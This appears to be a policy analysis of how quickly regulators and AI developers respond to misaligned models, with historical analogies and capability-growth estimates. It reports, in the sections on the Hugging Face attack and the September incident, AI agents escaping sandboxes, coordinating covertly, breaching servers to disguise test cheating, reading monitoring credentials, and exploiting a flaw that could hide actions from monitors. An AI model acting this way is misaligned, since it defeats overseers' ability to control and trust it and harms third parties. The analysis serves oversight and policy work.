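| Federal law after the Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 July | None by 4 December | None | Still running |

The Commerce Department acted quickly because it already had the power it needed and only had to write a letter. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had to create new powers first, which takes years, but they only have to do it once. The European Commission can now seek a recall without a new law. Having a power doesn't guarantee speed, though, since the Commission spent its first four months asking the companies questions.

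The European total overstates the delay because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission gained the power to enforce them 44 months after ChatGPT's release, and 32 of those months came after negotiators had agreed on the law. Companies needed time to prepare, and experts had to write the Code of Practice. California, by contrast, spent almost eight months on a bill that the governor vetoed, and the law that replaced it can't stop a release.

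Even a developer can be slow to detect an attack by its own agents. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Before GPT-6 Astra launched, its misalignment had been detected and some British officials knew about it, but nobody with the power to stop the release chose to.

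### How far models advance in the meantime

A lag of a year matters more if models improve quickly. The usual yardstick is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

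2^(*L*/*d*)

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold during a 12-month lag before a restriction takes effect.

The four-month figure is the rate in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that growth has recently been about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, uses a different measure, the length of task a model can do without writing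 out any reasoning, and finds that it has doubled only about once a year.

The table applies these four rates to three lags. The shortest runs from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to 4 December.

| Lag | Tenfold a year | Doubling every 4 months | Threefold a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2.4× | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| 12 months | 10× | 8× | 3× | 2× |
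| 23 months (California) | 83× | 54× | 8× | 4× |

A model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. The numbers are most useful as a warning about rules that name particular tests or abilities, because the models will have changed by the time the rules apply. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about ten weeks, so a year-long proceeding about one model would probably end after customers had moved on to another.

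Under the formula, slowing the models' progress would also gain time. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, growth over a 12-month lag would be about 2.8-fold instead of eightfold. This is the logic behind Amodei's call for "pacing". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

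### Is progress speeding up or slowing down?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of acceleration. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that, by Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research but called that share very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about that either.

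Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

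Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the main case for slower progress, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

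OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed account. The estimated success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes models' attempts to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

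The fast and slow measures matter for different kinds of misalignment. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in hacking, where a break-in either succeeds or fails. So the four-month doubling is probably the better guide to agents that attack computers unasked. The slower measures are a better guide to when a model could run a research programme alone. The yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues found is somewhat reassuring about monitoring, since a model that must write down its reasoning to do long tasks will find it harder to hide a plan.

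### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops nearly stopped new approvals in under three years, without a new law. In February 1996, British supermarkets were selling tomato paste made from GM tomatoes, with clear labels and a lower price, and it sold well. The mood changed over the following year. In March 1996, the British government admitted that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn, American ships brought in soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM soya. In January 1997, the European Commission approved a GM maize although nearly all national governments had declined to support it, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks.

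Supermarkets acted on GM food before most ministers did. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. In February 1999, newspapers reported the scientist Arpad Pusztai's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. By the time the Royal Society judged his study flawed, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer had joined Carrefour and other continental chains in seeking GM-free suppliers. Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé had also announced similar plans in Britain, within days of one another that April.

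On 24–25 June 1999, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. Seven other governments made a softer declaration. The Commission could in principle have overridden them, as it had done with the maize, but it stopped pushing applications through. Approvals resumed only in May 2004, after the EU had adopted the rules. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay.

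Retailers caused most of the change on the shelves, because they removed GM ingredients that were still legal. Ministers halted new GM crops, which supermarkets had no power to do. Neither did much about animal feed: imports of GM soya continued, and shops didn't have to label meat from animals that had eaten it. The two kinds of pressure also reinforced each other, so it is impossible to say what percentage of the change came from each.

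The retailers acted mostly because of market pressure. Each chain feared losing shoppers to the others, and ordinary soya did the same job at a modest extra cost. Cloud companies and large business customers could similarly refuse to sell or use a misaligned model, but they would often have to settle for a weaker one, which is a bigger sacrifice than switching to ordinary soya.

The GM case also weakens the assumption that a fast public response means the danger is real. Scientific reviews since then have generally found approved GM foods no riskier than conventional ones. Europeans acted quickly because they distrusted the regulators and because the product was in their kitchens. The public may therefore stop a safe product quickly and overlook a hidden fault in one it likes.

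### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public health experts raised concerns before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Some of the victims hallucinated and had to be restrained.

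In response to the accident, New York City and several other places quickly banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 its maker, Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales nationwide. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, held a conference that month. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognized the danger.

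A government committee then compared 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, some exposed to leaded petrol and some not. In January 1926, it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that manufacturers followed safety rules. It recommended further study because its own work had lasted only months and could not rule out harm that took longer to appear. The government didn't fund that study, and sales resumed. For the next four decades, most research on leaded petrol's health effects came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive.

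The scientific consensus started to break in 1965, when Clair Patterson, a geochemist, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Federal officials acted in 1973, setting limits that would cut the lead in petrol step by step. They also acted because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution rules. Average blood lead among Americans fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after the refinery deaths, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

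Detection and awareness took almost no time here. The long delay came because officials responded to the accident but missed the larger danger. They could make factories safer, which dealt with the deaths that newspapers had reported, but their study was too short and too small to find damage that built up over years. The industry then controlled most of the evidence. The same could happen with a model that misleads its users in small ways. The developer would fix the embarrassing example, a brief test would find no further problem, and few outsiders would have the data to show that one remained.

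### Does an accident speed up the response?

A warning shot is a visible accident that shocks a society into acting. People who expect one to help can point to Elixir Sulfanilamide, an American medicine that killed more than 100 people in the autumn of 1937. A bill to regulate drugs had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and the deaths led Congress to pass it in June 1938. The law required manufacturers to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

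That case had advantages that an AI accident may lack. A draft law was ready, the victims were identifiable, and nobody doubted which product had killed them. Advocates of AI rules can prepare the draft in advance, so it makes sense to write bills before a majority supports them.

The critics' first objection, that people will explain an accident away, fits the refinery deaths well. Amodei sees the same risk in the Hugging Face attack. He thinks people can easily dismiss it because the damage was small, or treat it as one company's failure, although other developers have had similar incidents.

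A second objection is that the first serious accident may be irreversible. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that killed very large numbers of people or overthrew the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people who worry about such disasters expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. If Christiano is right, legislation on a timetable like California's would come too late, and only existing powers or the companies' own decisions could help.

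Zvi Mowshowitz gives a less extreme version in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Legislators can reasonably follow both parts of this advice by giving officials an emergency power soon and refining the detailed rules afterwards.

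Mowshowitz also complains that many people changed their forecasts only after METR's report, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Their delay is understandable, since both companies profit from seeming to be near a breakthrough, but it means that experts became aware only after an outside body got access. METR then published on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, when most reporters were busy with the results.

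### July to November 2026

The Hugging Face attack is the nearest thing so far to a test of the warning-shot argument. These were the main political reactions:

| Date (2026) | Reaction | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | No |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their open letter | No |
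| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and Altman agrees | No |
| 14 September | Press reports describe a Senate draft letting Washington block unsafe models | Only if it passes |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduce a ban on superintelligent AI | Only if it passes |
| 29 September | Trump and six executives sign the White House Accord | No |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | No |
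| 30 November | Amodei proposes five principles for a federal law | No |

The first bill came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with a sponsor from each party. By 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. At the four-month doubling rate, time horizons would have slightly more than doubled in those 136 days.

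Congress took twice as long to act after the Elixir deaths, even though a bill was already waiting, so four and a half months is not slow. Barnett's prediction that politicians would respond once failures became visible looks more plausible than it did before these months. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

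It is also hard to say how much of the reaction the attack caused. A bipartisan House draft on AI was already public on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, and Anthropic had called for a power to block models that same month. The changes after the attack were partly in content. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

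The Senate's draft AI bill would have put a duty of care on AI companies but also overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The elections probably contributed as much as the attack did. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This seems to conflict with the polls in which most voters named the economy or democracy as the top issue, but a voter can call AI a major factor without ranking it first, and the exit poll question also covered data centres. Politicians may respond to the higher figure anyway. Lau and colleagues treat it as an apparent mandate to act on AI, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response.

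### Writing a rule for the last accident

The AI Kill Switch Act was a response to the breach at Hugging Face, but as written it might not have applied to that breach. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

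The exemption is sensible because testers need to provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time, but a better one would end when a model affects anyone outside the test. Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, wants it to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. If it did, Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules, making them due by about the end of March 2027, eight months after OpenAI's disclosure. With a doubling every four months, that means fourfold growth before the rules are due. If the bill passed in June instead, growth by the deadline would be about tenfold.

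Anthropic's leaked draft bill would alert the government to dangerous models much sooner but make halting them slower. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received in June. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, so the response need not come too late if the evidence is ready.

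While Congress debated, the companies' own pauses were the only new limits on frontier models in the United States after July. Their dates are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training its next model. Anthropic had told investors in October, before it went public, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The blogger accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "substantial". With a four-month doubling time, six weeks corresponds to growth of about 30%.

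### Which faults leave time to respond

A late response can still work if the fault is visible, the harm builds up gradually and someone can undo it. People detect a visible fault and become aware of it sooner, and gradual harm gives them longer to decide what to do. If the harm is reversible, a late decision can still undo most of it.

GPT-4o's flattery met all three conditions fairly well. Users could see it, most of the harm was spread across many separate conversations, and OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. Some users may have suffered lasting harm before the rollback, but OpenAI responded fast enough to protect most people. In such cases, laws add little except a reason for the developer to test the model more carefully before launch.

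A model that falsifies research data or deliberately underperforms in tests is closer to leaded petrol. The harm is gradual, and a developer can withdraw the model, but users may never notice that anything is wrong. Slow harm is then a disadvantage, because no single day is bad enough to cause alarm. People have time to respond but will probably waste it unless somebody without a stake in the product measures the fault, as Patterson did with lead. Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits are most valuable in such cases.

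Agents that break into other people's computers are a borderline case. Victims often notice, though they may not know who attacked them, and a developer can shut down a model on its own servers within hours. The damage in July was small enough to repair. But if a response took 12 months, it would have to deal with agents that could work on much longer tasks, and in hacking the fastest estimates of progress are the most plausible. The time available is shrinking, so an emergency power that officials can use within days is more useful than a thorough law that arrives in 2029.

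Responding afterwards won't help if a model escapes its developer's control and can't be shut down, or secretly sabotages the training of its successors. An escape may be obvious but irreversible, and sabotage could stay hidden until it had affected every later model. Public awareness can help only if it comes before any such model exists, so it would have to be based on the behaviour of weaker models and on forecasts that many people will dispute. Officials would then need the power to refuse permission for training or internal use, because the damage could be done before a general release.

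## What stopping a release leaves unaffected

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The model that carried out most of the break-in was built for research. OpenAI never meant to sell it and was not deciding whether to release it at the time. A rule that applies at release does not affect such a model, and it has little effect on a model whose weights are already public or whose developer is under another government's jurisdiction.

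### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran as agents with fewer safeguards than customers get. Each agent was in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the others. The agents got out, left messages for each other in a shared internal system, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

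METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigated separately at OpenAI's request. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts and asked them to cover only 7–13 July, so the description of the earlier weeks relies on OpenAI's own account.

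The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers without solving its exercises. According to METR and Redwood, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make the cheating look legitimate. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to beat. Some agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical.

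The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an earlier alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June on-call staff investigated the agents' activity after a monitoring alert and decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know the agents were communicating. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three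 days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

Blocking a release would have changed none of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July after weeks of government review, also took part on a smaller scale, but its agents were running inside OpenAI's evaluation. Customers' versions may well have been safer, since OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both estimates benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI tuned its monitoring using what it had learned from the attack. Even so, they suggest that the company protected the products it sold more strongly than the models it was still testing.

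The law may have a similar gap, since lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer never put on the market.

### The September incident and the pause

OpenAI strengthened its controls over the summer, but on 20 September an agent got round them during a training run. The agent was supposed to be working offline, but it used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved that month for other reasons.

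A delay of hours is a great improvement on July, when the agents' activity went on for more than a week before anyone connected it to Hugging Face. It still exceeds the 30-minute standard that OpenAI had set in August for severe alerts, though it is unclear whether this alert counted as severe.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no easy escape route that agents could have hidden from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

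On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

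The pause shows that a developer can stop a training run within hours if it wants to. No outside authority ordered the pause, and OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened.

### Research by unreleased models

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that AI companies often use new models to build the next ones before the public gets access. This period can last months, and a company can learn a lot from a model in that time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June.

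OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had done fewer workdays than people. These figures count running time, which is a generous measure because an agent can spend eight hours achieving very little. People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

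According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

Neither set of figures separates released models from unreleased ones, so the share of research that runs on models the public can't use is unknown. Both companies also assess themselves. Anthropic's earlier evidence on internal use came partly from a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". The new index uses work records, which should be more reliable, but outsiders would need access to the records to check it.

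In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. At this scale, a fault that occurs once in ten million decisions would occur about 100 times a month, even if no customer used the model.

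Safety work gets far fewer resources than capability work. In a sample week in July, it took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company considers this figure conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it helped both equally.

### Rules for training and internal use

The obvious response is to extend the rules to earlier stages, as Amodei's five principles would. They would require risk assessments before training and internal use, and let officials stop either. OpenAI wants a weaker law that would require developers to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself, but wouldn't let officials intervene. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research. It considers the effects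 on the speed of AI development and on risk less well understood, but still supports some preparatory action.

A rule that names one dangerous model may mostly change which model a company works on. According to OpenAI's records, the company restricted its Astra-class models to higher-security environments on 7 August because of their possible hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction made the riskiest model harder to use but hardly reduced the total amount of training.

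Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps to build its successor has a different weakness. Anthropic's 14-day trial of the idea exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. The objection is fair, since a better method for training models to follow instructions could easily count as either safety or capabilities work. The rule would need an embedded evaluator to check borderline cases, because customers and regulators cannot see the research.

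### Models that anyone can download

Even a well-designed recall would not remove an open-weight model from use. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by only 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These percentages compare ratings on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 3.3% lead on a rating of about 1,500 is roughly 50 points, which means voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time under the standard rating formula.

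That difference is small, but people voting on chatbot answers aren't testing whether a model can work alone for a day, where the gap may be much larger. The lag in months is a more useful measure. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, would add about two months because American companies keep their best models in-house longer before release.

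If a government permanently blocked an American model because it was dangerously good at hacking, and other developers carried on as before, people could download a similar model about seven months after the planned launch. The delay would still help anyone repairing software before attackers got the same abilities.

The block might gain more time than that, because followers learn from what the leaders release. Chinese developers use distillation, train on similar data that has become cheaper, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader, and estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind without it. Blocking one model would remove only part of this help, so 13–14 months is an upper limit. American companies are already making their models harder to copy, which may have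 reduced the time a block could add.

Hacking ability tends to reach every developer eventually, but a particular tendency to deceive users may not. If a misaligned model is blocked, its customers could therefore switch to another company's model that is equally capable and better behaved. But some might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. OpenAI can watch what GPT-6 Astra does for its customers, while a developer that has published its weights can't see what the copies do.

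When OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it trained a version the way an attacker might and compared its biological abilities with those of existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, because other open models came close on most of the tests. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer compares its model only with the latest open competitor, the abilities of freely available models can rise substantially without any one release looking decisive.

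### A six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of pre-training is an example of how restraint can set a developer back. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* reports that, by Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds 6–12 months. The table uses those gaps and assumes that the company that delays loses the full six weeks while its rivals continue at the same speed.

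| Lead before the delay | Lead afterwards | Share of the lead used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month over an American rival | The rival is about 12 days ahead | All of it |
| 3 months over an American rival | 1.6 months | 46% |
| 6 months over Chinese developers | 4.6 months | 23% |
| 12 months over Chinese developers | 10.6 months | 12% |

The delay matters far more for competition between American companies than between countries. A company that is a month ahead would lose first place, while the United States would keep most of its lead even on the lowest estimate. But five such delays in a row would use up a seven-month lead if Chinese developers didn't also slow down.

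The pause probably set Anthropic back less than the table suggests. Anthropic continued smaller-scale work, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian news report. The company also kept selling new products, and launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Holding Mythos back until June set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote that it had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though Claude Fable 5 still led the benchmarks when it came out.

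### Does restraint just pass the lead to someone else?

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if one company paused alone, it would only change who leads, without giving society the time to deliberate that a pause is meant to provide (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Anthropic therefore wants a way for companies in several countries to slow down together and check on one another. Anthropic benefits from an argument for continuing its own work, but the table supports the claim as far as American rivals are concerned.

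President Trump applies the same argument to countries. He opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Amodei partly agrees and rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Their opponents reply that a lead is valuable partly because the leader can use some of that time for safety. Amodei argued this himself in early 2025, when he proposed using export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and devoting part of it to safety, as Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports. He now estimates the lead at a year or less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underestimates it, especially if the lead is judged by whether China could advance the frontier by itself rather than catch up.

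Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America is so far ahead in computing power that safety rules would have little effect on the race, so little that "even the sign is uncertain". This is persuasive about testing and paperwork, but keeping a flagship model off the market for months would affect the race much more. Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

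ChinaTalk distinguishes slowing development from delaying release. If American companies had to use less computing power, or less AI in their research, they would lose a sizeable part of their lead, though probably not all of it. If they kept building and only released models later, the gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, would probably hold or widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. For example, if following the leaders saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, both sides lose about the same amount of time.

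These estimates depend on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps, and on the assumption that more computing power will keep improving models at about the past rate. If they are roughly right, delaying release is the restraint that reduces a country's lead least, but it does not limit internal deployment. During the delay, an American company could build a more capable misaligned model and use it in its own research. By these estimates the country would keep its lead, but the danger inside the company would grow.

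A company that fears acting alone might also hope that others will follow its example, but there is little sign so far that companies copy expensive restraint. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, but it did not respond to the six-week delay by delaying a release itself, and its two training pauses in 2026 followed its own incidents.

Cooperation between governments has barely begun. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the channel. A government that hears quickly about a rival's escaped agents can warn its own companies, and regular talks are a necessary start for anything more ambitious. But neither country has agreed to hold back a model, and such an agreement would need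 a way to check what happens inside the other's laboratories. Amodei treats verification as one of the main obstacles.

### What a release ban still does

Even with these gaps, a ban on release greatly reduces the number of people who use a faulty model. A flattering or deceptive chatbot does most of its harm through ordinary conversations with millions of customers, whereas a company's own staff are fewer and better able to notice the fault. A ban protects less against agents that attack computers unasked, as when OpenAI's research model reached Hugging Face, which wasn't using it.

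Blocking a release also makes the next model less attractive to build. Developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Dean Ball made this point in June when he objected to the government's limits on GPT-5.6 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Someone who wants slower development can accept this argument and treat it as a reason to support the limits.

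The size of the effect depends on what a model is worth to its developer without customers. Let *C* be the cost of building it, *R* the revenue from releasing it, *V* the value of using it internally, and *q* the chance that officials block the release. Building the model pays if

(1 − *q*) × *R* + *V* > *C*

Suppose a model costs 100 to build and would earn 150 if released. If the company gains nothing from using it internally, a chance of a block above one in three makes it unprofitable. If internal use is worth 40, the chance of a block would have to be above 60%. If internal use is worth more than 100, the company would build the model even if it were certain never to sell it.

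As AI takes over more of the research, *V* rises, so the threat of a ban should deter developers less. For now, most of the money comes from customers, so a developer that expected officials to block misaligned models would have good reason to spend more on alignment before training the next one. This incentive depends on the ban covering rivals too. ChinaTalk doubts that the revenue American companies lost would simply go to Chinese ones, but an American competitor with a similar model on sale could win many of the banned company's customers within weeks.
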